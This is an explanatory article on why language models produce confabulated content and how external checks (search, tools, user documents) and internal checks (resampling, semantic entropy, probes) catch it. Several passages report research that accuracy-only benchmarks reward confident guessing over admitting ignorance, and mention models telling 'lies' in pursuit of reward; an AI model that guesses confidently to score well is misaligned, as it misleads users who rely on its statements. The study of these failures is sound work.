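# External and internal grounding in AI systems, and how each catches confabulated content

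## What confabulated content is and why language models produce it

A large language model is a neural network that takes some text and estimates what is likely to come next. Chatbots, search assistants and software agents all run on such models, and all of them sometimes make specific, confident statements that have no basis, such as citing court cases or journal articles that don't exist or reporting measurements that nobody took. Researchers usually call these *hallucinations*, a loose term for false or unsupported model output. *Confabulation*, a word from neuropsychology, refers to only part of the problem, though writers disagree about which part.

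Two kinds of checks can catch such statements. External checks compare a statement with something outside the model, such as a document, a program's result, a sensor reading or a person's answer. Internal checks use only the model, by sampling its answer again, having it review its draft, or reading the numbers it computes while it writes. What either kind can catch depends largely on how the statement came about.

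### How a model writes

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A model may receive the name "DEEPSEEK" as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step, the network takes all the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one token, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process repeats a few hundred times to produce a paragraph.

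Training sets those probabilities in two stages. Pretraining adjusts the network's weights to predict the next token across a huge body of text. Post-training then pushes the model toward behaviour its developers want, such as following instructions. Neither stage adds a step in which the model looks up a fact before writing it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts. Developers can connect it to a search engine or database, but it still writes the answer one token at a time.

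In many documents, the words "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in" are followed by 1932, so a language model gives that year nearly all the probability. The grammar of "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" (Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI) calls for a date just as strongly. But if the training text never gave his birthday, no date stands out, so the model spreads the probability over many dates and draws one at random. In both cases the reader sees only a date, not how the probability was spread.

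In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 this birthday question and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because the real date is in autumn.

Invented answers also use the same vocabulary as correct ones. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) uses answers that people wrote to questions they did not know the answer to. One answer, about a type of US retirement account, invented a flat 15 percent withdrawal tax and mandatory payouts at 65, but all its terms came from financial regulation. Software that compares texts by meaning rates such an answer as very similar to the correct one. A network trained to reproduce the style of its sources should show this effect at least as strongly as people do.

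### Five claims in a draft note

Suppose an assistant built on a language model drafts a note to a client about a traffic study. The draft makes five claims:

1. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932.
2. The load figures come from a 2019 journal article, which the note cites by name.
3. A 15 percent rise on 2,480 vehicles a day gives 2,852.
4. "I checked the traffic counter and it shows no gaps this week."
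5. "As you asked, cyclists are excluded."

All five sentences read equally well. The opening year is right, and many documents support it. The journal article does not exist. The arithmetic is correct, and anyone can redo it. The sentence about the counter is supported only if the assistant's software queried the counter and got back a week of data without gaps, which a reader can't tell from the sentence itself. The sentence about cyclists depends on what the client wrote.

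### Unsupported and false are different things

*Confabulated content* here means a specific statement that a system presents as fact although nothing available to the system supports it. Support can come from the training text, documents and messages in the model's context, or a tool's result. A statement is *grounded* when it depends on something that bears on whether it is true.

Under that definition, a confabulated statement can be true. If DeepSeek-V3 had blindly guessed Kalai's real birthday, a one-in-365 chance, its answer would have been true but still unsupported. Such cases are familiar to philosophers of memory. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) describes an imagined patient who has lost access to the facts of his own life and, when asked his age, gives the right number by chance. Another imagined patient, a hypochondriac, "remembers" having had thyroid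 cancer on little or no evidence, and did have a cancer that no doctor ever found.

Bernecker argues that such claims have the wrong causal history because what the patient says does not depend, in the right way, on what he once experienced. The same test works for a model. If the bridge had opened in 1934, the documents would give 1934, and the model almost certainly would too. But the three guesses at Kalai's birthday could have been exactly the same if he had been born a week later.

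A statement can also be false even though a source supports it, as when an assistant copies the wrong opening year from a misprinted brochure. Checking the assistant's note against the brochure won't catch the error, and correcting it requires a better source.

Research on hallucination often does not distinguish these cases. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, but note that another common definition includes anything not grounded in the training data or the prompt. They also cite the standard distinction between *intrinsic* hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, and *extrinsic* ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 percent defined it as a confident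 or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. All but one said that researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so. A published "hallucination rate" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

### Three meanings of confabulation

*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* defines clinical confabulations as false memories produced without intention to deceive, and adds that patients feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who has memory problems from damage to the frontal part of his brain. When asked how long he has been married, Henry says four months, although it has been 30 years. When asked how he could then have four children, he says they are adopted, which is also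 false. He is sincere both times, and he fills the gap in his memory with something plausible given what he still knows.

The clinical sense of confabulation depends on sincerity, which nobody knows how to verify in a language model, and on memories of a life, which a model does not have. Only the gap-filling carries over. Two groups of researchers have tried to make it measurable, and their approaches are nearly opposite, even though Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.

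Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, define a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed (the number that fixes the random draws). In their example, a model asked for the molecular target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect KRAS G12D, even though its instructions are the same. They exclude consistent errors learned from bad training data, "lies" told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning, on the grounds that these have different mechanisms.

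Kim and colleagues take a question that the model has answered wrongly and ask it again with paraphrases, altered instructions and different sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the correct answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*, after an old experiment in which people say that Moses took two of each animal onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no version produces the correct answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation. If none does but at least one reply is hedged or "I don't know", they label it expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination.

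These labels depend on how the model is prompted. On two small open models, 36 percent of wrong answers counted as confabulations when the instructions required an answer. When one instruction invited the model to admit uncertainty, that figure fell to 4 percent, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 percent to 32 percent. Extra paraphrases can also turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so Kim and colleagues treat their confabulation rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. They then tested 14 detection and mitigation methods against the labels.

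So the sotorasib error, a textbook confabulation under the 2024 definition, is a semantic illusion by the 2026 test, because sampling again recovers the right answer. A *self-consistent error*, a wrong answer that the model gives every time, falls outside the 2024 definition but is a central case under the 2026 one. The table shows which errors each sense includes, with the clinical sense applied by analogy.

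| Case | Clinical sense | Answer changes when sampled again | No rephrasing recovers the right answer | Confabulated content here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that vary and never hit the right one | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A wrong answer that other samples get right | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same wrong answer every time, with no source behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same wrong answer every time, from a misconception in the training text | Doubtful | No | Yes | No |
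| A right answer by luck | Disputed | No | No | Yes |

The wider sense in the last column suits someone deciding whether to send a note. Both research definitions require the claim to be wrong, so nobody can apply them without the correct answer, which isn't available at that point. The sender can at least investigate whether anything supports the claim.

### Why training leaves gaps that models fill

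*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed account of the causes. *Nature* published this revised version of the account in April 2026. One part covers pretraining, and the other covers what happens afterwards.

The pretraining part compares writing valid statements with recognising them. Take all plausible texts and divide them into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. Assume that the training text contains no errors at all. Now turn the model into a classifier: it accepts a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Test this classifier on a mixture, half of it real training text and half errors picked uniformly at random. Kalai and colleagues prove that

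error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in classifying − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If it wrongly accepts an error, that error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. The error therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. If the classifier wrongly rejects valid texts, the training text contains a good deal of material to which the model gives low probability. If the model's total probability below the threshold matches that of the training text, there are too few valid texts to account for all of it, so the rest must go to errors.

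δ measures the difference between those totals, which is a weak form of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to drive δ toward zero because, when the totals differ, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would improve the model's predictions.

If a person's birthday never came up in training, no pattern separates the true date from the others, so a classifier errs about half the time. The bound doubles that rate, which gives an error rate near 100 percent. The correction |V|/|E| is tiny because each person has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates. Spelling does follow patterns that a classifier can learn, and models seldom misspell. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would match its training text very poorly, and pretraining rewards matching that text.

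Nobody can list the facts that a training set lacks, but a statistical method from Alan Turing helps estimate how common such gaps are. It uses the share of observations that appear exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this method to show that, for arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least the share of training facts seen exactly once, minus δ and two small corrections. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the two corrections are roughly half a percentage point each. The bound is also close to the best achievable error rate, because they construct a calibrated method that barely exceeds it. National capitals appear many times in training text, so the bound for them falls to zero, and models rarely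 get them wrong.

Post-training could in principle teach a model to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth may well score it below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

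The *Nature* version adds measurements from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and only 20.8 percent wrong, because it declined to answer most of the rest. A leaderboard based on accuracy ranks o4-mini above GPT-5-mini. When the questions came with a statement that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini stopped declining to answer and got 21.8 percent right, compared with 20.2 percent for o4-mini.

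Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple safeguard on four stronger models, generating two answers and withholding the reply if the answers disagreed. Accuracy fell for all four models, and GPT-5's fell from 49 to 42 percent. When one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised all four models' scores, and GPT-5's average rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who measured only accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. Kalai and colleagues propose a scoring rule with a confidence threshold stated in the question.

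### How far the argument reaches

Some of the assumptions are harmless. Real training text contains errors, and most facts can be written in more than one way, but both should raise the error rate, so the lower bound still holds. The calibration assumption matters more, because the bound applies to a model fresh from pretraining, and post-training can break the match between the model's probabilities and the text. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for these base models. For example, a system that answers from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates.

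The link to facts seen once also requires those facts to be arbitrary, meaning random and independent of one another. An earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, relied on a similar assumption. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version's basic bound no longer gives a meaningful limit once the training set is large enough, which might suggest that more data would solve the problem. It adds that removing this dependence on size requires an extra assumption about how regular the facts are.

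The argument about grading shows that models have an incentive to guess, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from that incentive. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The SimpleQA results are consistent with the incentive explanation but do not show how large the effect is.

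The theory explains only part of the draft note. It explains well why the opening year of a famous bridge comes out right, but it explains the invented journal article less well. Publications get mentioned on personal pages, in CVs and in other papers, so few should count as facts seen only once, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a different cause, that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. They give a similar explanation for errors in letter-counting. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave two or three as the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which they attribute to the network processing tokens, a format poorly suited to the task. Faulty arithmetic on the vehicle count would be a similar kind of error.

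The theory applies even less to the claim about the traffic counter. Whether the assistant queried the counter this week is a fact about this one session, so no training text could contain it. The theory also defines errors using only the prompt and the response, and Kalai and colleagues list cases that depend on hidden context among its limits. Even where the theory does apply, it gives only a minimum error rate over many questions, so the person about to send the note can't use it to identify which of the five sentences may be wrong.

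## How to tell an external check from an internal one

A check's name is a poor guide to what its verdict depends on. A thought experiment works better. Suppose the model and everything it has written stayed the same, but the fact a claim is about changed, and so did whatever would normally record that fact, such as archives, databases, instruments and people's memories. If the check's verdict could change as a result, the check is external for that claim. Otherwise it is internal.

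*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes that the Bank of Canada's policy rate is 4.25 percent. Software fetches the central bank's latest figure, 5.00 percent, and flags the mismatch. If the bank had set the rate at 4.25 percent, the same sentence would not have been flagged. A check that instead asks the same model for the rate ten more times would return the same ten answers whatever rate the bank set, as long as the model and its random draws were held fixed.

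The model's claim about the Sydney Harbour Bridge is grounded through training, but the model was frozen before anyone ran a check. That grounding therefore can't help a check catch something the model learned wrongly or something that has changed since training ended.

This distinction is close to one in *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs* (2025), which separates comparison with outside data from checks that rely on knowledge in the model's weights. By this test, internal checks include both the white-box and the black-box methods that *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) contrasts. White-box methods read token probabilities or hidden states. Black-box methods need no access to the network's workings; SelfCheckGPT, for example, only compares answers that the model has written.

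### What could reach each of the five claims

Looking up the bridge's opening year in an encyclopedia or a newspaper archive is an external check, because those records would be different if the bridge had opened in 1934. Asking the assistant again is an internal check, because it doesn't compare the year with anything outside the assistant, although the answer is probably right anyway for such a well-documented fact.

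A search of a bibliographic database can show whether the journal article exists, but finding out whether the load figures come from it requires reading the article's text. A check of the title alone would pass a real article that contains no load figures.

The test is hard to apply to the arithmetic, since 2,480 plus 15 percent can only be 2,852. But the two inputs are ordinary facts, and checking them means going back to the traffic records.

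When an assistant says "I checked the traffic counter and it shows no gaps this week," it makes two claims. The claim that it queried the counter can be checked against the *trace*, a log that the surrounding software keeps of which tools the model called and what they returned. The claim that there are no gaps can be checked against the counter's own data by querying it again. The assistant could be right about the gaps even if it never queried the counter.

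The evidence for the last claim is in the client's messages. Comparing the note with them is an external check even if the assistant does it, because the client wrote the messages and could have written something else. If the client made the request by phone, the assistant's context contains no evidence of it, so someone has to ask the client. Whether the figures really leave out cyclists is a separate question that depends on how the counter or the analyst sorted the traffic.

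### Hard cases

A calculator sits outside the model, but it observes nothing. Since no change in the world alters the sum, the test has to be reversed, keeping the fact fixed and changing what any language model involved has learned. With a model that is worse at arithmetic, the calculator still returns 2,852, while a self-review might well give a different verdict. The calculator therefore counts as external. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of methods for getting models to fix their errors, also lists code interpreters and proof assistants as external tools. But a calculator can't detect that the true count was 2,840 vehicles. A proof checker has the same limit, because it only confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated assumptions. It will pass a valid proof that starts from a false assumption about traffic.

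Terminology is least settled when a second language model judges the first. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) calls this "external validation", and Kamoi and colleagues count feedback from stronger models as external information. Yet if the second model has no search engine or other tool, its verdict on the bridge depends only on its own weights and the text of the note. If the bridge had actually opened in 1934, but the note and both models' weights were the same, the verdict would be the same too. The check is therefore external to the first model but internal to the pair. A newer second model may have learned of changes that came too late for the first, which is useful, but its knowledge also stops at some date. Adding a search engine makes the check external because the search results come from outside both models.

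An assistant that works over several days may save notes to a file and read them back later. The model wrote these notes, so the test holds them fixed. Suppose Monday's note reads "counter checked, no gaps" and a gap appears on Wednesday. On Friday the note is unchanged, and it would read the same if the assistant had never queried the counter, so checking against it is internal. Checking against a raw counter reading that the software saved on Monday is external, because a gap before Monday would have changed the reading, though it can't show Wednesday's gap either.

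Checking a claim about a user's document against the document itself is an external check, because the model did not write the text. Checking a claim about the world against the document is external only to the extent that the document would have been different if the facts were different. A carefully edited history of a bridge can be used to check the year it opened, because a different opening year would have led to a different date in the text. A traffic report from March can't be used to check whether a road was closed in May, because it was written before then.

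Whether a web page written by an AI counts as an external check depends on where its content came from. If a model generated the page from sensor feeds or official records, the page changes when the facts change, so the check is external. If a model wrote it from its weights alone, comparing a claim with the page amounts to asking that model. If the page contains the assistant's own earlier answer, retrieval returns the assistant's own text. These pages can look identical, so it is safer to trace the claim back to something that a person or an instrument recorded.

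Developers can test software agents with simulated tools, in which a language model makes up what a real tool might return. When an agent queries a simulated traffic counter, it gets a table of readings, and the trace accurately logs both the query and the table. But the readings weren't measured on a real road, so checking the agent's note against them is an internal check that only compares one model's output with another's. The log shows that a call took place, but someone has to know how the developers connected the tool to tell whether a real counter answered it.

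A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it handles text. Developers might look up thousands of citations on the web, label each one as real or fabricated, and train a probe to predict the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) groups trained detectors with retrieval as methods that depend on external data, which is a fair description of how the detectors are trained. But the probe is an internal check, because it reads only activations when it runs. If a journal published the assistant's invented article tomorrow, the probe would give the same score.

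### Whether a check makes the same mistakes

The calculator is useful even though it observes nothing, so access to the fact isn't the only thing that matters. A check also has to catch the model's errors, which it can't do if it tends to make the same ones.

A second check adds less evidence when it tends to make the same mistakes as the first. Suppose half of a set of claims are true, and a check passes 90 percent of the true ones and 30 percent of the false ones. A pass multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 90/30, or 3, which raises the probability from 50 to 75 percent. If a second check has the same rates and errs independently, its pass multiplies the odds by 3 again, and the probability reaches 90 percent. If it always repeats the first check's verdict, the probability stays at 75 percent. If it passes 60 percent of the false claims that the first check passed, and 90 percent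 of the true ones, the probability rises to about 82 percent.

Independence here means that once someone knows whether the claim is true, the first verdict gives no further help in predicting the second. With A for the claim and E₁ and E₂ for two reports that it is true, the condition is

P(E₂ | E₁, A) = P(E₂ | A) and P(E₂ | E₁, not A) = P(E₂ | not A)

*Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Erik Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recounts the philosopher C. I. Lewis's 1946 explanation of why agreement between independent reports is strong evidence. Lewis imagined several unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. False witnesses could have told any of a great many stories, so they would rarely agree by chance, and their agreement makes the story highly probable. Blind guesses at a birthday also rarely agree, and DeepSeek-V3 gave three different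 dates for Kalai's.

Samples from one model are independent only in their random draws, because they all come from the same weights. If the weights strongly favour a wrong date, every sample is likely to repeat it, so ten matching samples are little better evidence than one. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) makes this point about any error that training has consistently encoded. Two models from different companies share less, but they have learned from much of the same web, so their errors overlap too.

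External checks can also share errors with the model's training text. Suppose a wrong opening year spread from a popular website into both the training text and the search results. A search will then confirm the model's mistake. The search is still an external check, because correcting the website would change the result, but it isn't independent, because both errors came from the same website.

| Check | Could a changed fact change the verdict? | Are its errors different from the model's? |
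|---|---|---|
| Calculator or proof checker | No contingent fact to change | Yes |
| Second model without tools | No | Partly |
| The model's own saved notes | No | Hardly |
| Document from the user | Yes, if the document follows the fact | Usually, unless the model learned the same error |
| Web page written by an AI | Only if the page draws on records | Depends on the model and its sources |
| Tool simulated by a model | No | Partly at best |
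| Probe trained on web-search labels | No | Partly, because the labels came from outside |

### The case against calling internal checks grounding

There is an old philosophical argument that an internal check provides no grounding at all. In a version about meaning, *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything in themselves, and not only to the people who read them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Every entry explains unfamiliar symbols with more unfamiliar symbols, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. Harnad proposed connecting basic symbols to the senses, so that a system could identify a horse from sensor data before it used "horse" to define anything else.

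Coherence theories of justification hold that beliefs gain support by fitting together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two standard objections to these theories. The isolation objection is that coherence is internal to a system of beliefs, so it's unclear why it should be any guide to the world outside. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system, there could be other equally coherent systems that contradict it.

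Suppose one model is trained on ordinary text and another on text in which every document gives 1934 as the year the bridge opened. Each would repeatedly give its own year and confirm it when asked to check its answer. A reader couldn't tell from the answers alone which model is right. *Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* draws the same conclusion about sampling, confidence estimates and models that judge other models, which it says measure "internal model states", not "correspondence with truth".

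Lewis's witnesses suggest a solution, but Lewis required each report to have some credibility of its own, however slight. A report has none if it leaves the probability of the claim unchanged, so that P(A | E₁) = P(A). A witness who gives such a report is just as likely to give it when it is false as when it is true. Each report then multiplies the odds by 1, so any number of independent reports leaves them unchanged. Laurence BonJour, a leading coherence theorist, denied in 1985 that individual credibility was necessary, but Olsson later proved Lewis right under the independence condition above. The philosopher Michael Huemer has questioned whether the proof's conditions capture what BonJour's side means, and another critic blames the result on the use of probability theory. If the proof applies, agreement can strengthen existing support but can't create it. The value of an internal check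 then depends on whether the model's statements have any credibility to begin with.

### The world's imprint on the weights

The title of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) refers to the vectors, or lists of numbers, that language models use in place of Harnad's symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world even if the model has only processed text, provided the states meet two conditions. A state must carry information about something in the world, even if only through a long chain of causes. A process such as learning must also have selected the state because it carries that information.

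The training text meets the first condition because the people who wrote it live in the world, and this shapes their language. Humans depend on similar chains. Most people know about enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts about it really are about uranium. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to chatbots' further training, in which human raters reward factual accuracy. This favours internal states that help produce true answers.

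Coelho Mollo and Millière also cite experiments in which models trained on text reflected some of the structure of the world. In one, researchers used the internal states of several language models to predict the GPS coordinates of cities better than chance. In another, GPT-3 saw a few colour names paired with their numerical codes and then gave good codes for colours not among the examples. They don't treat this match of structure as enough by itself, because it is easy to find some mapping between almost any two sets of things.

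Their argument is about meaning, and even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that what a model writes is true. A state that represents the world can also misrepresent it, and they say accuracy is irrelevant to their argument. But their first condition helps with Lewis's requirement. If the weights carry information about the bridge, the model's answer starts with some credibility. Agreement among samples can then add a little more by showing that the answer comes from the weights rather than from chance in sampling.

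Harnad rejected the argument in *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He accepts that most words get their meaning from other words, and estimates that about 1,000 need a direct connection to the world before definitions can supply the rest of the dictionary. But someone has to be able to recognise and handle the things those 1,000 words refer to, and a model that only processes text can't do this for any of them.

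Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that being caused by things in the world is different from responding to them. Cells in a frog's eye fire when a fly crosses its field of view and stop when the fly leaves. Flies have influenced a language model's states through the people who wrote about them, but no fly controls those states now. Likewise, a photograph of a cat records the scene but doesn't change when the cat moves. Cojocariu also imagines settlers on Mars who bring a model trained on Earth. "Outside" now means a lethal vacuum, and the settlers' language soon adapts, but the model keeps suggesting a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

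The Mars example resembles the test for external checks, since the world changes while the weights stay fixed. Cojocariu draws a stronger conclusion, that language models have no referential grounding at all, but checking their output doesn't depend on whether that is true. A photograph is still evidence of where the cat was, and a person's memory of when the bridge opened is also a trace that doesn't respond to the bridge today. In a later post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves call the models' complete dependence on human intermediaries a substantial difference from biological cases.

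So the weights are a limited kind of evidence. They don't change after training, and they contain only part of what people wrote down. Most people's birthdays, for example, aren't in them. The weights also don't record which document or year an answer came from, even though training text is full of dates. If a model has learned several past values of the Bank of Canada's interest rate, it may give the one that appeared most often.

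An internal check gives evidence about the model, and about the world only indirectly, through the model's training. It can often reveal a guess. Disagreement between samples is more informative than agreement. If three samples give three different birthdays for one person, at least two are false, and no external source is needed to know that. Agreement shows only that the answer is stable. A stable answer is probably true for the opening year of a famous bridge, but it is less trustworthy where a misconception is common, and worthless for this week's counter data.

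Arithmetic and logic are exceptions. *Vector Grounding?* describes mathematics as purely syntactic, meaning that following the rules for the symbols is enough to get the right result. A model that carefully redoes the sum in the traffic note can in principle verify it completely, though the calculator makes far fewer mistakes.

### Word meaning, conversation and faithfulness

So far, *grounding* has meant that a statement depends on something that bears on whether it is true. The word has other uses, and confusing them leads people to expect too much of a check.

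Harnad's problem is how words come to refer to things. The sentence "The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1934" refers to a real bridge and a real year, which is why it can be false. A system that solved Harnad's problem could still confabulate, as people do.

Coelho Mollo and Millière quote Clark and Brennan, who in 1991 used "grounding" for the process by which participants in a conversation try together to establish that they have understood what was said. A client and an assistant may agree that "vehicles" excludes bicycles, and so understand each other, while both rely on a wrong count.

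In work on retrieval, a grounded answer is usually one that matches the documents in the model's context, which researchers also call *faithfulness*. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* distinguishes this from *factuality*, which is consistency with knowledge of the world. When an answer is checked for faithfulness, an intrinsic hallucination is one that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic hallucination is one that adds something the source does not support. Kalai and colleagues instead use "extrinsic" to mean a conflict with the training data or the outside world. A true sentence that the source does not support is therefore an extrinsic hallucination only under the first definition.

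The misprinted brochure mentioned earlier gives 1923 as the bridge's opening year. A faithfulness check passes a summary that copies this year, even though it is wrong. It flags a summary that gives the correct year, 1932, which an assistant might write because its training text overwhelmingly gives that year. The check works as intended in both cases, because it only compares the summary with the brochure.

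A faithful statement is true only if the source is true on that point. If 5 percent of the dates in a collection of brochures are wrong, a perfect faithfulness check still leaves 5 percent of the copied dates wrong. An assistant can also copy an accurate source word for word and give a wrong answer. Last year's central bank bulletin gives the correct rate for last year, and a report on one traffic counter may be accurate about a road that the note doesn't discuss.

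How much this matters depends on what the client asked for. A summary of the brochure should include 1923, perhaps with a note about the likely misprint, but if the client wanted to know when the bridge opened, someone has to check another source.

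## Sampling again and asking the model to review its draft

An operator who has no other source available can still check an answer by running the model again. They can sample several answers to the same question and see whether they agree, or show the model its own draft and ask for a review. Both are internal checks, so they need no documents.

### Semantic entropy

Sampled answers often differ only in wording. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris", and a comparison of the text alone would count three different answers. Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulations, compares meanings instead. The procedure has four steps:

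1. Sample several answers from the same model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, given the question. If both do, they go in the same group.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, then rescale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, where P(C) is the probability of group C:

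SE = − Σ P(C) ln P(C)

Some commercial models don't reveal token probabilities. For these models, the share of samples in each group can be used as that group's probability, and Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well.

Suppose someone asks the assistant which journal article the load figures in the traffic note come from. Five samples name one article twice, another article twice and a third article once. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, so

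SE = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.05 nats

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. A score of 1.05 nats is about as much uncertainty as a choice among 2.9 equally likely answers, because e^1.05 is about 2.9. If all five samples name the same article, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. If they name five different articles, the entropy is ln 5, or 1.61, the highest possible score for five samples. The operator picks a cut-off and withholds, flags or looks up any answer that scores above it.

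The grouping step can separate answers that agree or combine answers that differ. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the software put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups, which made a sound answer look uncertain. For a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, it grouped "brain" with "central nervous system", which hides a real disagreement. Farquhar and colleagues advise anyone using the method in production to inspect examples from their own field.

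They tested semantic entropy on six open models and five sets of questions, on subjects including trivia, biology and school mathematics. Its average AUROC was 0.790. AUROC is the chance that a check scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Entropy computed over wordings instead of meanings reached 0.691. Some of the wrong answers were ones the model repeats every time, which the method isn't designed to catch, so it should score above 0.790 on the arbitrary errors it is meant for.

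The experiments used ten samples per question, though Farquhar and colleagues say about five is plenty. They estimate that generating the extra answers and comparing them brings the total computation to roughly ten times that of a plain answer.

### Checking a whole paragraph

When a model writes a paragraph again, the new version mostly differs in what it covers. One version of a biography may cover family and another work, even if the model is certain of every fact in both. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the text into single claims. For each claim, a language model writes several questions that the claim would answer. The original model answers each question three times, and the software computes the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average entropy across its questions.

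They tried this on 150 claims from biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people, all notable enough for a Wikipedia page but without extensive biographies online. Semantic entropy worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

The question "In which month did the article appear?" assumes that the article exists, and a model may answer it the same way every time. Asking "Where do the load figures come from?" allows for a different answer.

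### Errors that never vary

Sampling can only catch an error that changes when the model answers again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well errors that don't change can be detected. They counted a wrong answer as a self-consistent error if the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all meant the same thing. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built separate test sets for self-consistent errors and for errors that varied, with equal numbers of errors and the same number of correct answers in each. The table gives the range of AUROC across the four models and two subjects, trivia and science.

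| Check | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65 to 0.86 | 0.46 to 0.63 |
| Asking the model whether the answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |
| Probe on the model's own activations | 0.86 to 0.92 | 0.69 to 0.79 |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 0.89 to 0.95 | 0.79 to 0.88 |

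The top row's scores follow partly from the definition, which counts an error only if every sample agrees. Such errors have almost no entropy. Some correct answers vary between samples and so look more suspect than the errors, which would explain the scores below 0.5. The other rows all fall too, although the definition doesn't require it. Even a probe trained to detect errors from the model's activations has more trouble with the ones the model always repeats.

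Taking more samples helps only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If it gives a particular wrong answer 90 percent of the time, five samples will all give that answer in 59 percent of cases, and ten samples will in 35 percent. If it gives the wrong answer 99 percent of the time, ten samples will all give it in 90 percent of cases.

A larger model doesn't solve the problem either. Tan and colleagues counted errors in nine models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that vary between samples became much rarer with size, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors overall, but sampling will catch a smaller share of them. Tan and colleagues don't know what causes the self-consistent errors, but suggest that they may come from common misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training.

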